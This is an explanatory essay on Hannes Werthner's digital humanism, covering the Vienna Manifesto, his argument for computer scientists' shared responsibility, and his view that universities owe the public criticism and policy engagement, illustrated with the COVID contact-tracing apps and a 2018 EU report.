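# Hannes Werthner on the responsibility of computer scientists and universities

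## Who is Hannes Werthner, and what led him to this argument?

Hannes Werthner is an Austrian computer scientist. Until he retired, he was professor of e-commerce at TU Wien, the Vienna University of Technology, and from 2016 to 2019 he was also dean of its Faculty of Informatics. In 2019 he started the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, a statement of eleven principles on how people should design, regulate and teach digital technology. He argues that computer scientists share responsibility for what their work does to society. He also argues that universities have a duty of their own because the public pays for them, and that this duty includes criticism and taking part in public debate and policy.

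Werthner came to this position through business computing. TU Wien's profile *Hannes Werthner* lists his research fields as e-commerce, e-tourism (the use of information technology to plan and sell travel), recommender systems and network analysis. A recommender system is software that chooses which products, films or news items to show a particular person. A common method uses a large table of ratings, clicks or purchases, with a row for every user and a column for every item. The program calculates how similar the rows are, finds the users most similar to that person, and ranks the items they liked that the person has not yet seen. Werthner has since criticized this part of his own field, writing that people seem to have absolute freedom on the Web while a similarity calculation of this kind determines what they see.

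He also co-founded Tiscover, an online travel platform from the early days of the Web. In the interview *Digital Humanism* (2024), he told the media theorist Gunther Reisinger that it was a very early version of the platform idea, and that it later changed owners and disappeared. He said he had become "an observer of missed opportunities in e-commerce", especially Austrian ones, and that many European projects failed because local, regional and national interests conflicted. His thinking therefore combines commercial disappointment with worry about democracy, and the two are not always easy to separate when he writes about Europe's dependence on American platforms.

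At the university he set up the Vienna PhD School of Informatics and an innovation centre for the faculty, and he started welcome.TU.code, an initiative to support refugees. Since 2011 the International Federation for IT and Tourism has given a lifetime achievement award in his name. According to TU Wien's later profile, in retirement he curates a digital humanism fellowship programme at the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna.

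### From "absolute nonsense" to "the system is failing"

Werthner likes to begin with a story from the first ENTER conference, a meeting on information technology and tourism held in Innsbruck in 1994. Beat Schmid of the University of St. Gallen spoke about electronic markets, where buyers and sellers find each other and do business over a network. Larry Press, from California, described digital agents, programs that would act online as copies of their owners. The audience responded, "This is absolute nonsense." The sceptics included academics as well as people from industry, and Werthner admits that the organisers also had doubts. He told the story in a 2021 essay, and he and his fellow editors repeated it in their introduction to the essay collection *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022).

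Nearly everything the two speakers described later came true. By Werthner's count, seven of the world's ten most valuable companies in October 2020 were platform companies, up from two in 2013. He attributes the speed of this change to network effects. Each new user makes a platform more useful to the others, so the largest platform pulls further ahead. He grants that platforms made transactions cheaper and that information technology, which he calls the "operating system" of society, kept society running through the COVID-19 pandemic.

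Werthner is troubled by where the same process led. He follows an argument by Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University. The early builders of the Web wanted information to be free. Without payment from readers, services had to rely on advertisers, who pay for clicks and for data about users. Companies therefore collected as much data as they could and tuned their services to hold attention, and the largest collectors won. The consequences Werthner lists include monopolies, surveillance by companies and states, fabricated news and closed bubbles of opinion. As a further example, he writes that Britain and France gave up their national contact-tracing apps during the pandemic because Apple and Google did not support the centralised design the two governments had chosen.

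Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, had already supplied the slogan. "The system is failing", he told the *Guardian* in November 2017, and he complained that advertising revenue built on clickbait did not help to promote truth and democracy. (Werthner's essays date the remark to 2018.)

Reisinger asked Werthner whether any special occasion had prompted the turn to digital humanism. He mentioned a book, discussed below, and the discussions of an international advisory board he had set up. The computer scientists in those discussions saw how much they were changing, he said, "but at the same time we have an uneasy feeling about it". He was recalling this five years later, but the record partly supports him, since by 2018 he had already co-authored a European report on automated decision-making and its legal and ethical problems. His unease did not turn him against technology. In the abstract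 of a keynote lecture reproduced in TU Wien's *WebSci'24* (2024), he wrote that information technology may help to solve the world's crises and is also part of the problem.

### Informatics and digital humanism

Werthner prefers the word "informatics" to "computer science", and this choice supports his argument. He takes his definition from Kristen Nygaard, the Norwegian Turing Award winner who helped invent object-oriented programming. In 1986, Nygaard defined informatics as the science of "information processes and related phenomena in artifacts, society and nature". Computers are only one place where such processes occur. A hospital's admissions procedure and an election campaign are information processes too. By this definition, a researcher who studies how a ranking algorithm alters an election is still doing informatics.

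For a similar reason he dislikes the word "digitalisation". Digitising something only means representing it in discrete units. He told Reisinger that the past decades have brought an "informatization" of society, in which people formalise and automate whole work processes and in some cases political ones.

The definition widens what computer scientists should study. It cannot by itself show what responsibilities they have, because a biologist can study epidemics without being responsible for them. Werthner also needs the premise that computer scientists make the things whose effects they study.

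Digital humanism, his name for the practical side of this view, is an approach to describing, analysing and influencing how technology and people shape each other, with human rights as its standard. Werthner stresses the influencing. He likes to say that technology is not "god given", and he rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt.

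Werthner did not coin the term "digital humanism". In their 2022 introduction, the editors credit the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the writer Nathalie Weidenfeld with bringing it into the German-speaking world in *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018), the book Werthner mentioned to Reisinger. From it he takes the idea that human beings author their own lives and are answerable for what they think and do, and that a democratic society depends on people who can decide freely. In *Akteure, Instrumente und Themen für eine Digital Humanism Initiative in Wien*, a study for the City of Vienna, Strassnig, Mayer and colleagues (2019) trace an earlier use of the term to the cultural historian Milad Doueihi. In 2013 Doueihi presented digital humanism as a fourth type of humanism, after those of the Renaissance, the European encounter with Asian cultures, and twentieth-century anthropology. The researchers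 also found writers who used the term in nearly the opposite sense to Werthner's, for something close to transhumanism, the hope that technology will carry people beyond their human limits.

Digital humanism differs from the digital humanities, though the two are easy to confuse. Scholars in the digital humanities apply computational methods to the material of the humanities, as when a historian uses software to trace a word through a century of newspapers. Digital humanists ask what computing does to people and how to change it. Werthner calls this "reflective computer science". The distinction is less clear than he suggests, since Strassnig and colleagues cite a description of the digital humanities that includes critically reflecting on how people produce and share cultural knowledge, and intervening in that process.

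Critics have long objected that humanism's classical ideal of the educated human being supported a belief in European cultural supremacy. Werthner and his co-editors answer that digital humanism has no colonial mission and opposes colonial tendencies in today's technology. They cite their own stance on digital sovereignty as evidence, which is more a statement of intent than a rebuttal. A newer criticism, in *Cyber Humanism in Education* (2025), is that digital humanism tends to keep humans and technologies conceptually apart. This is half right. The manifesto describes a "co-evolution of technology and humankind", but it also sets the two against each other when it calls for people to shape technologies instead of letting technologies shape people.

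### The workshop of April 2019

Werthner was dean of the Faculty of Informatics at TU Wien when it held the first workshop on digital humanism on 4 and 5 April 2019. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) and the city's department for economic affairs supported the workshop. According to TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*, more than 100 people from universities, public bodies, industry and civil society came to hear 12 invited speakers and a closing panel. One session dealt with the history and impact of information technology, another with humans, society, AI and ethics, and the last with the dynamics of a "new world" and possible answers to it. The participants included computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers, historians, sociologists, anthropologists, economists and political scientists.

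Werthner says the starting point was the scientist's responsibility, an idea he takes from Karl Popper. The other model was the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna in the early twentieth century to work out what the new physics meant for human knowledge. The participants came away convinced that informatics alone could not provide good enough answers, and that people can influence how technology develops.

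Hans Akkermans, a professor of business informatics in Amsterdam, suggested writing a manifesto instead of a volume of proceedings. Werthner told Reisinger that the text was meant as an "outcry", addressed to those who decide and also "to ourselves, because we also participate in decision-making". He conceded that the group was mostly addressing people who already agreed. He remembered the participants adopting the manifesto at the workshop. According to TU Wien's summary, however, somebody proposed the text in the closing session, and the participants finished it in an online discussion over the following weeks. The document's date, May 2019, fits TU Wien's account.

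The city had its own interest in digital humanism. It commissioned a study by Strassnig and colleagues, published in July 2019, which recommended digital humanism as an unmistakable story for a Vienna that wanted to become Europe's digital capital. Three of the study's four authors worked for the fund that had supported the workshop, and two of those three, Michael Strassnig and Michael Stampfer, are also authors of the manifesto. These connections help explain why a statement by professors found official backing so quickly, though they don't make the academics' worries less sincere.

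### What the manifesto contains

TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) has 32 authors. Werthner is listed first, and he and seven others give TU Wien as their affiliation. The group also includes Vardi, Akkermans, Edward Lee of Berkeley and Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council. Because the manifesto is a group's text, no sentence in it can safely be attributed to Werthner alone.

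Its first five principles are about technology and the state:

- Designers should build digital technologies that promote democracy and inclusion.
- Privacy and freedom of speech should be at the centre of the work.
- Laws, after broad public debate, should secure fairness, accountability, transparency and accurate predictions in software.
- Regulators need to intervene against technology monopolies.
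- Humans must go on making the decisions that can affect human rights, with automated systems only in support.

The other six concern the people who produce and pass on technical knowledge:

- Informatics must work with the social sciences, the humanities and other sciences.
- Universities have a special responsibility as places of new knowledge and critical thought.
- Researchers in universities and companies must engage openly with society and reflect on their methods.
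- Practitioners share responsibility for the impact of information technologies and should understand that no technology is neutral.
- New curricula should combine the humanities, the social sciences and engineering.
- Teaching about informatics and its social effects should start as early as possible.

More than half of the document is about the conduct of the professions that most of its authors belong to. This focus is unusual in a protest against large technology companies, and Werthner has built on this part of the document more than on the rest.

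The wording differs between versions. In the English PDF of July 2019, the principle on privacy has a second sentence, which says that social media and online platforms "need to be altered" to better protect free expression, information and privacy. TU Wien's current web version lacks that sentence and does not note the change. The sentence remains in the German *Wiener Manifest für Digitalen Humanismus* by Werthner and colleagues (2026), a re-edition in the journal *Medienimpulse*. The German versionLabels the "core principles" "Kernforderungen" (core demands), uses "haftbar" (legally liable) instead of "accountable" for what decision makers must be, and omits the reference to accurate predictions.

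All three features were already in the German version of 2019, which Strassnig and colleagues printed as an annex to their study. The journal describes its 2026 text as slightly edited, and the edits are tiny. In many places the gender asterisk has gone, so that "Forscher\*innen", researchers of any gender, has become "Forscherinnen", which normally means women researchers. Werthner makes a more significant change in his own later summary of the principles, where he writes that regulators must intervene to "break up" monopolies, which is more specific than anything his co-authors signed.

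More than 1,000 people have signed the manifesto, and TU Wien's layperson's version, which the EU project EUDHIT wrote, restates it in plain language.

The texts Werthner wrote alone or with one or two colleagues are the better sources for his own views. The essay with the Innsbruck story appeared online in the journal *Electronic Markets* in 2021. *It Is Simple, It Is Complicated*, written with Julia Neidhardt and Stefan Woltran, followed in the 2022 collection, and the chapter "Digital Transformation, Digital Humanism: What Needs to Be Done" appeared in a 2024 textbook. His book came out in German in February 2025, as TU Wien's *New Books on Digital Humanism* announced, and later that year in English as *Digital Humanism: On Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence*. His page at TU Wien also lists a keynote from November 2025 and a preprint from January 2026, both titled "The Role of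 Computer Science in the Age of AI".

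## Why does he hold computer scientists responsible for the effects of their work?

Werthner makes this case in pieces, across essays, lecture slides and a textbook chapter. In order, the pieces form an argument of five steps:

1. Software now runs much of society. Werthner argues for this with the examples already given, such as the pandemic and the rise of the platforms. In his summer school slides, *Digital Humanism Introduction* (2023), he adds that the digital world is a public space in which taking part is almost mandatory for anyone who does not want to be excluded.
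2. The design of software embodies choices and values. He argues for this mainly through fairness. A team that wants fair search results must decide whether to be fair to sellers, to readers, to some group of readers or to society at large, and no formula makes that decision for them.
3. The makers of software hold power over users they never meet. In his 2024 textbook chapter he borrows the term "abstracted power" for this from Peterson and colleagues (2023). He explains the idea but offers no evidence of how common it is.
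4. Technology is neither God-given nor determined, so people can change its course. He mostly assumes this.
5. Those who understand and build software must therefore help to steer it. In 2021 he wrote that the central position of informatics "requires humility and a sense of responsibility". He assumes the moral principle that this step needs.

Peterson and colleagues define abstracted power as influence or control over a system, process or dataset that hides the consequences from the person who has it, or distances that person from them. Programmers routinely use abstraction to hide the inner workings of a component so that others can use it without understanding them. Abstraction can also hide the people a system affects. Suppose an engineer at a hotel-booking site changes the ranking to give more weight to hotels' commissions. The engineer sees revenue rise on a screen, but a small guesthouse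 drops from the first page to the fifth and loses its summer trade, and nobody at the company hears about it.

Werthner concludes that this kind of abstraction is an exercise of power. That conclusion is a little hasty, because an engineer who is distant from the consequences may have little control over them and may only be carrying out a manager's order.

His rejection of determinism is less secure. He himself describes how network effects concentrate the Web in a few companies, largely regardless of what individual users want. In *It Is Simple, It Is Complicated*, he, Julia Neidhardt and Stefan Woltran grant that policymakers sometimes seem powerless against the market. They reply by stating their belief that no higher being is in charge and that history follows no fixed course. Werthner gives better evidence in the 2024 chapter. Doug Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, wanted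 machines to augment people instead of replacing them, and volunteers in Taiwan's g0v community build tools that help citizens follow and influence their government. These cases show that other designs were possible, but not that such designs could have beaten the advertising platforms.

The largest gap in Werthner's argument is the step from its premises to its conclusion. Someone could accept that software is powerful, value-laden and changeable, and still say that parliaments should steer it. Werthner needs a principle that ties knowledge or power to duty, and for this he refers readers to Karl Popper.

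### Popper and the physicists

Popper presented "The Moral Responsibility of the Scientist" at a symposium in Salzburg in 1968. He argued that pure scientists once had only one duty beyond those everybody has, to seek the truth, but that this no longer holds because almost any branch of science may find an application. Scientists should therefore try to foresee the unintended consequences of their work and warn early about the ones to avoid. Popper based this duty on knowledge, adapting the saying "noblesse oblige" (nobility obliges) into "sagesse oblige" (wisdom obliges). He also proposed, for discussion, a new version of the Hippocratic oath for science students that would put loyalty to humanity before loyalty to teachers and colleagues.

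Werthner takes little from Popper beyond the general duty. He leaves out the oath and the ranking of loyalties. In his own essays, he cites Popper only when explaining the origins of the 2019 workshop. The joint essay has one question on the subject, which is whether academics have thought about their responsibility as Popper described it.

Leaving out the oath perhaps matters little. The American Association for the Advancement of Science found sixteen such oaths for scientists or engineers proposed in the twentieth century, and opponents feared that people would use an oath to stop research they disliked, such as work on stem cells. Leaving out the ranking of loyalties is more serious, because a programmer whose employer profits from a harmful product needs to know which loyalty comes first.

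Popper's principle is also hard to reconcile with abstracted power. Popper asks scientists to foresee consequences, while Peterson and colleagues describe people whose position keeps them from seeing the consequences. To reconcile the two, Werthner would have to add a duty to investigate, for instance by measuring how a change in ranking affects people outside the company.

The debate is older than Popper's paper, and physicists began it. Akkermans (2023), in *The Social Responsibilities of Scientists in the Digital Age*, took summer school students from the nuclear physics of 1939 to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and on to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955. Its signatories urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully because any future world war would bring nuclear weapons into use. Akkermans relies most on an article that the philosopher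 Bertrand Russell published in *Science* in 1960. Russell argued that a scientist is also a citizen, and that citizens with a special skill have a public duty to see that it serves the public interest. Akkermans lists four ways for scientists to meet that duty:

- teaching the public and politicians about the effects of technology
- investigating its likely consequences, including unintended ones
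- working on beneficial applications and against harmful ones
- helping to write sound policy

This is closer than Popper's oath to what Werthner asks of his colleagues. It is also more modest, since a scientist can do all four without claiming the right to decide anything.

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, disagreed. He argued in 1947 that scientific knowledge is so valuable to society that scientists should be free of other social responsibilities while they produce it. Times Higher Education's *Beware the diabolical in the sublime* gives the standard reply. Such detachment may have been reasonable when decades passed between a discovery and its use, and different people handled the two, but now applications often follow at once, from the same people in the same place. This reply applies even better to software than to physics, because a company can use a new ranking method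 as soon as its researchers finish it. It applies less well to pure theory, because a mathematician who proves a theorem about graphs has little more idea than Bridgman did of who will use the result. Werthner and his co-authors accept part of Bridgman's worry when they write that norms can conflict with the freedom of research.

### What "shared" responsibility means

According to the manifesto, practitioners share responsibility for the impact of information technologies. But in a joint essay, Werthner, Neidhardt and Woltran write that computer scientists "cannot or even should not be the sole driving force". They explain that people in informatics like to solve problems and do not always see the side effects and long-term effects of their solutions.

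They then argue that the artefacts of computer scientists have at least as great an impact as the steam engine had in the industrial revolution. But it was workers and their unions, together with intellectual leaders from many backgrounds, who organised the workers and devised social welfare, not engineers. Later in the essay the three authors add that understanding a steam engine does not lead straight to Marx's critique of political economy.

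The comparison with the steam engine shows well why technical knowledge is not enough. But a sceptic could also use it against Werthner's larger claim, by saying that society made the steam engine safe without any special conscience among engineers. The history of boiler safety supports Werthner better than his own example does. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to investigate why steamboat boilers exploded, and in 1852 Congress passed a law on boiler safety and inspection. Responsibility was shared between the people with technical knowledge, who found out what made boilers burst, and the legislators, who made precautions compulsory.

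The word "responsibility" also has two meanings here that Werthner does not separate. It can mean deserving blame or owing compensation for something that has happened, or having a duty to help put things right. He mostly means the second, forward-looking kind. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory of it in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), using the example of clothes made in sweatshops. She argued that people who contribute to an unjust system through ordinary, lawful acts are not guilty of it but share a duty to change it, which they can fulfil only by acting together. On this reading, Werthner is saying that the engineer at the booking site belongs to a group that must help change how such sites work, not that the engineer ruined the guesthouse.

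This reading also explains why he starts with the technology's makers. *It's Not the AI – It's Each of Us!* (2025) places responsibility on everyone who uses the technology. Users do have choices, but if taking part is almost mandatory and the system's workings are hidden, they have fewer than the people who design it.

### Many hands

The forward-looking reading helps with what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980, an idea the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in the 1990s. One team collects the data for a recommender system and another trains the model. A manager sets the target, advertisers pay for the result and users click on it. The usual test of whether a person caused a harm is whether it would have happened without them. For almost everyone involved, it would have, because a colleague would have done the same work. By this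 test, almost none of the contributors caused the harm, even though they produced it together.

Akkermans's slides include a case of this kind. In July 2022 Robin Pocornie, a student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that the university's exam-monitoring software had not recognised Pocornie as a human being. The programmers of the face detection, the company that sold the product and the university that bought it all contributed to what happened. It was also hard to establish whether the software had discriminated against Pocornie. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted the university's evidence that it had not, but criticised how the university had handled the complaint.

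Courts have long been able to hold people liable without finding them at fault. BBVA OpenMind's *Technology and the burden of responsibility* recounts the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. A mill owner built a reservoir, and the water leaked through an abandoned mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been negligent and perhaps could not have known about the shaft. He still had to pay, because anyone who raises water above its natural level creates a hazard and is liable for the damage. A legislature could treat software companies in the same way. An injured person would then only have to identify the company, which would have a reason to find the fault.

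Moshe Vardi, a co-author of the manifesto, came close to saying that the conscience of computer scientists is beside the point if law can do this. In a January 2019 column in *Communications of the ACM*, "Are We Having an Ethical Crisis in Computing?", he argued that if society finds the surveillance business model offensive, the remedy is laws and regulations, not ethical outrage. An engineer who refuses to build a tracking system loses a job, and the company hires another engineer. A law against such systems binds every company, so none loses business to a less scrupulous rival.

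Werthner and his co-authors welcome ethics courses and guidelines but write that "ethics alone may not be enough". One of their reasons is ethics washing, the use of ethics programmes to look responsible and avoid regulation. They take the idea from Ben Wagner, who wrote in 2018 about ethics as an escape from regulation. The large platforms carry out most machine-learning research, try to prevent what they regard as too much regulation, and argue for regulating themselves. They can also limit internal criticism by dismissing their critics. As a warning, the essay cites Google's firing of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team.

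Their other reason would hold even if everyone were sincere. If everyone followed Kant's categorical imperative and acted only on rules they could want everyone to follow, the outcome could still be bad. The authors think of technology and society as evolving together, and they compare this evolution to an optimisation process that may stop at a local optimum. Someone who climbs in fog by always stepping uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill, which may be much lower than the mountain beside it. Similarly, when each person joins the messaging service their friends already use, one company ends up with the market, though nobody has done anything wrong. The authors add that unequal economic and political power already governs this process.

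If good behaviour by individuals can still produce a monopoly, then careful design is only a small part of computer scientists' duty, and the larger part is to bring what they know into politics, where people can change the rules. The essay ends with the point that such problems "need political answers". Vardi's objection is then much weaker, because legislators who want to regulate a recommender system need someone to explain how it works. But politics is slow, as the authors acknowledge with the example of the Tobin tax, a small levy on financial transactions that people discussed for thirteen years after the 2008 crisis without result.

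Other critics worry that computer scientists would assume too much authority. An essay on the Nobel Prize website opposes giving scientists, or any group of experts, the right to make ethical decisions alone when those decisions affect the public. Its author asks what people would have said of Western physicists who refused on principle to build the atomic bomb if Germany had then built one and won the war. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026), which includes the Vienna Manifesto among its examples, asks whose values designers have in mind when they promise a better future, and who would consider it better. Werthner's appeal to democratic decisions answers the charge that he wants experts to rule. His appeal to human rights only partly answers the question about values, because human rights rule out some designs but don't determine whether a search engine should be fair to shops or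 to their customers.

### "The Role of Computer Science in the Age of AI"

Werthner returned to the duties of his discipline in a keynote on 21 November 2025, titled "The Role of Computer Science in the Age of AI (or Digital Humanism?)". His abstract is in DIGHUM-RES25's *Program for Friday, November 21st* (2025).

He begins the abstract by expressing surprise at how far sub-symbolic AI (systems such as neural networks, which learn patterns from data instead of following written rules) has moved beyond generating text and translating. It now solves problems at doctoral level. He writes that it is even being applied to SAT, with results that surpass the human-made programs that won the competitions. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Each added variable doubles the number of possible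 assignments, so fifty variables give more than a quadrillion. The competitions compare speed on a set of test formulas, so a winning program isn't necessarily fast on every formula. He also remarks that AI has no generally accepted definition.

Werthner sees enormous potential and equally large social issues, including energy use, economic concentration and the question of what humanity is and what its role should be. He says computer science has never been so central to public discussion, which now extends to geopolitics and global regulation. The discipline is also changing from within. It used to aim at solving problems and, in its theory, at correctness, certainty and provability, but uncertain statements based on probability are now replacing these. Because the consequences are so large, it must also work with the social sciences and the humanities, almost as if it were becoming a social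 science itself. Werthner therefore sees a challenge to its methods from "inside" and "outside". The abstract ends by asking whether digital humanism provides a framework, without answering.

Others share this diagnosis. In November 2024 the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna held a workshop on it, *A Paradigm Shift in Computer Science?*, where Werthner moderated the opening panel. In March 2026 he took part in *The Role of Computer Science in the New World*, a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre for informatics. The workshop's organisers described the same move from deterministic models to opaque, probabilistic ones, and planned a new manifesto. Akkermans (2025) went further in *Decolonizing the Future*, calling digital technology a central source of power in the restructuring of society and saying that the self-image of computer science lags behind the facts.

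In 2021 Werthner had sounded less impressed by AI. In his forecasts he said he was sceptical about "strong AI", but he did not define the term. Philosophers use it for a machine that really understands, and many others use it loosely for a machine that equals people at nearly everything. His scepticism is now much harder to defend in the loose sense. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", November 2026). These proofs do not settle whether the machine understands them, which is what matters in the philosophical sense. The keynote abstract shows that Werthner was surprised by 2025, but he does not say there whether he has changed his mind about strong AI.

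Another of his 2021 forecasts, that data-driven methods would be combined with logic-based ones, has held up better. This is roughly what happens when a language model writes a proof and a conventional program checks every step. It also weakens the contrast he drew in the keynote. "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Although the model works by probability, the checked result is as certain as any theorem about a program. In such cases, AI has restored provability at a scale that was impractical for human experts.

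That certainty covers only what somebody chose to prove. A recommender system could be provably free of memory errors and still show its users whatever keeps them angry. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Deciding what a system should be for is among the most open-ended tasks, so proof checkers help least with the part of the work that Werthner cares about most.

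### Whether to leave

Werthner writes as a professor, for people who can speak freely. Engineers inside AI companies have less of that freedom but more direct influence, and in autumn 2026 some of them faced the question of responsibility personally. "AISN #81" (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

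Bengio's advice and Werthner's argument both start from the idea that people who build a technology are responsible for what it does. Bengio asks people in certain jobs to give them up, while Werthner asks the profession to work with other disciplines, speak in public and support regulation, which is a much smaller sacrifice for most of its members.

Resignation and collective action each partly make up for the other's weakness. A single resignation is limited by the problem of many hands, since the company can hire a replacement, perhaps one who worries less. Collective action is slow, and individuals can continue the same work while they wait for the law to change. A resignation can do more if the person then speaks publicly about what they know, or if many people leave together.

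The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its attempt to build a bomb. His colleagues finished the American bomb without him, and he spent decades organising the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

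## What does he think universities owe to public debate and policy?

Werthner thinks professors owe the public the use of their freedom to criticise. A tenured professor usually risks very little by publicly criticising a company's product, while an engineer who works for the company may lose their job over it. In a January 2024 interview with Reisinger, Werthner said that universities have a responsibility to society "in the sense of educating and thinking" because the public pays for them. He called them "the place to boldly contradict" and objected to the view that they exist only to supply knowledge and staff as cheaply and efficiently as possible. He said academics should also ask what is going wrong and what people could do better.

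Public money alone cannot support this conclusion, since taxpayers also fund motorway agencies without expecting them to criticise anyone. Werthner also needs the premise that society requires critics whose income does not depend on the people they criticise. He went on to say that the most critical universities are the large private ones in the United States, which work closely with industry and have large endowments. If he is right, secure funding matters more than public funding, which fits this premise. But this was only his impression, and there is evidence against it. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla reported in "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2021) that large technology companies had funded more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities.

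Werthner told Reisinger that universities can cooperate with companies without compromising scientific freedom if the rules are right, but that cooperation "mustn't become a case of outsourcing", because after two years the company will take the work wherever it is cheaper. That reason is commercial, and a better one follows from his own argument. If a booking platform paid a doctoral student to study its ranking, a student who chose the question and was free to publish the answer could tell the public that small guesthouses were losing trade. The student could not do so if the platform set the task and owned the results. Werthner did not say which rules he had in mind, but they would have to include a right to publish unwelcome results.

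### The contact-tracing apps

His main example of a technical question that became political is the COVID-19 contact-tracing app. Phones with the app broadcast short random codes over Bluetooth and store the codes they receive from nearby phones. When a user tests positive, somebody has to work out which other phones were close.

In a centralised design, the infected user's phone uploads the codes it has received, and a server run by the health authority identifies and warns the contacts. In a decentralised design, the phone uploads only the codes it has sent. All the other phones download that list and look for matches themselves, so the server never receives a record of who met whom.

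A central server lets epidemiologists see how an infection spreads. It also gives the government a partial record of who meets whom, which could expose a journalist's source or an affair. Singapore's government had promised to use its app's data only for tracing, but in January 2021 it allowed criminal investigators to use the data too.

Apple and Google settled the choice for most of Europe. Their operating systems, especially the iPhone's, restricted how ordinary apps could use Bluetooth in the background, so tracing apps worked badly on locked phones. In spring 2020 the companies jointly removed this obstacle, but only for decentralised apps. Germany dropped its plan for a centralised app in April, and Britain gave up its centralised app on 18 June. France kept its centralised app, StopCovid, despite the restrictions and relaunched it in October as TousAntiCovid, so Werthner is wrong to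 write that France gave up too.

Werthner concludes that companies, not states, now decide how crucial public services work. Two firms chose between two ways of matching codes without a vote in any parliament, and their choice determined how much a government could know about its citizens. In *Just Plain Dumb?*, Ray (2021) makes a similar complaint about the companies' near-total control of the smartphone market, and adds that the fear of collecting data deprived health authorities of useful information. *Whose smartphone is it?* (2021) asks whether two private companies should have such control at all.

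The case is more awkward for Werthner than he admits, because when the monopolists overruled elected governments, they imposed the more private design and so served the manifesto's principle on privacy. That design closely resembled DP-3T, a protocol by European researchers including James Larus of the Swiss university EPFL. *Contact Tracing Apps*, a chapter in the 2022 collection, presents the episode as proof that privacy by design has reached practice and as a lesson in its social limits. The design could also help public health. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that Britain's later, decentralised app prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 cases in its first three months, depending on the method of calculation.

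Werthner asks whether people should trust the big companies or their governments, and puts his hope in civil society and democratic institutions. In this case, though, the most influential academics were probably those who wrote a working protocol.

### How academics should speak

In *It Is Simple, It Is Complicated*, Werthner, Neidhardt and Woltran distinguish "ready-made science", which researchers have agreed on, from "science in the making", which they still dispute. The terms come partly from the sociologist Bruno Latour. In 2020, for example, researchers agreed that a server with everyone's contact codes could reconstruct who had met whom, but they had not yet agreed on how well Bluetooth signal strength measures distance on a crowded bus. Werthner and his co-authors want researchers to tell the public and politicians when they cannot give a certain answer, and to treat loud disputes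 among themselves as a normal part of science.

They also want citizens to take part, though they are rather pessimistic about how much people know. For example, they observed people with huge reservations about tracing apps announcing their vaccination appointments on Facebook.

Many technical researchers are reluctant to take part in public debate because they see their work as detached from social values. The essay also leaves the conflict between norms and the freedom of research unresolved. The conflict is smaller if freedom of research means the right to choose a question and publish the answer. A university can defend a professor's right to publish on face recognition while other professors argue publicly for limits on its use.

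A more serious objection is that academics who campaign will lose the public's trust. Experiments suggest that this depends on what they campaign for. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist. Calling for action on climate change hardly affected the scientist's credibility, which fell only when the statement supported building more nuclear power stations. In a study of 4,260 Americans, Floyd Zhang (2023) told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president, and Donald Trump's supporters then trusted the journal much less. Both studies tested only Americans, and each tested a single message. Still, they suggest that professors risk less by supporting a law than by supporting a party, and Werthner and his colleagues have mostly supported laws rather than parties.

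### The 2018 report

Werthner was advising policymakers before the manifesto existed. He was one of eleven authors, ten from universities and research institutes and one from Intel, of a report on automated decisions based on machine learning. Larus, Hankin and colleagues (2018), in *When Computers Decide*, made ten recommendations:

1. Set standards of fairness, with citizens, companies and governments all taking part.
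2. Create ethics committees, and possibly a European agency to oversee these systems.
3. Teach engineers to build social values into a design from the start.
4. Define who is legally responsible, and reconsider the blanket disclaimers of liability that come with nearly all software.
5. Examine the economic consequences fully.
6. Make operators disclose what data they collect and how they use them.
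7. Increase public funding for non-commercial research significantly.
8. Teach all university students about machine learning.
9. Add social and ethical education to technical training.
10. Inform the public, with computing professionals briefing the press.

Several of these are value judgements, on which a computer scientist has no more authority than anyone else. Larus and colleagues saw this problem and called it dangerous to "outsource" ethical questions to expert committees or to industry, but their second recommendation asks for ethics committees. These positions are consistent only if the committees advise and elected politicians decide. Larus and colleagues can help most where a value judgement depends on a technical fact. They can explain, for instance, that a system trained on biased human decisions may reproduce the bias, and leave voters to decide how much bias to tolerate and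 what trade-offs to accept.

According to Informatics Europe, the sponsoring organisations presented the report in Brussels on 8 March 2018 at an event with members of the European Commission. The EU has since done some of what the report recommended. Its AI Act led to a European AI Office, and a 2024 directive makes software producers liable for defective products. Many other groups had asked for similar measures, and there is no documented link between either law and the report.

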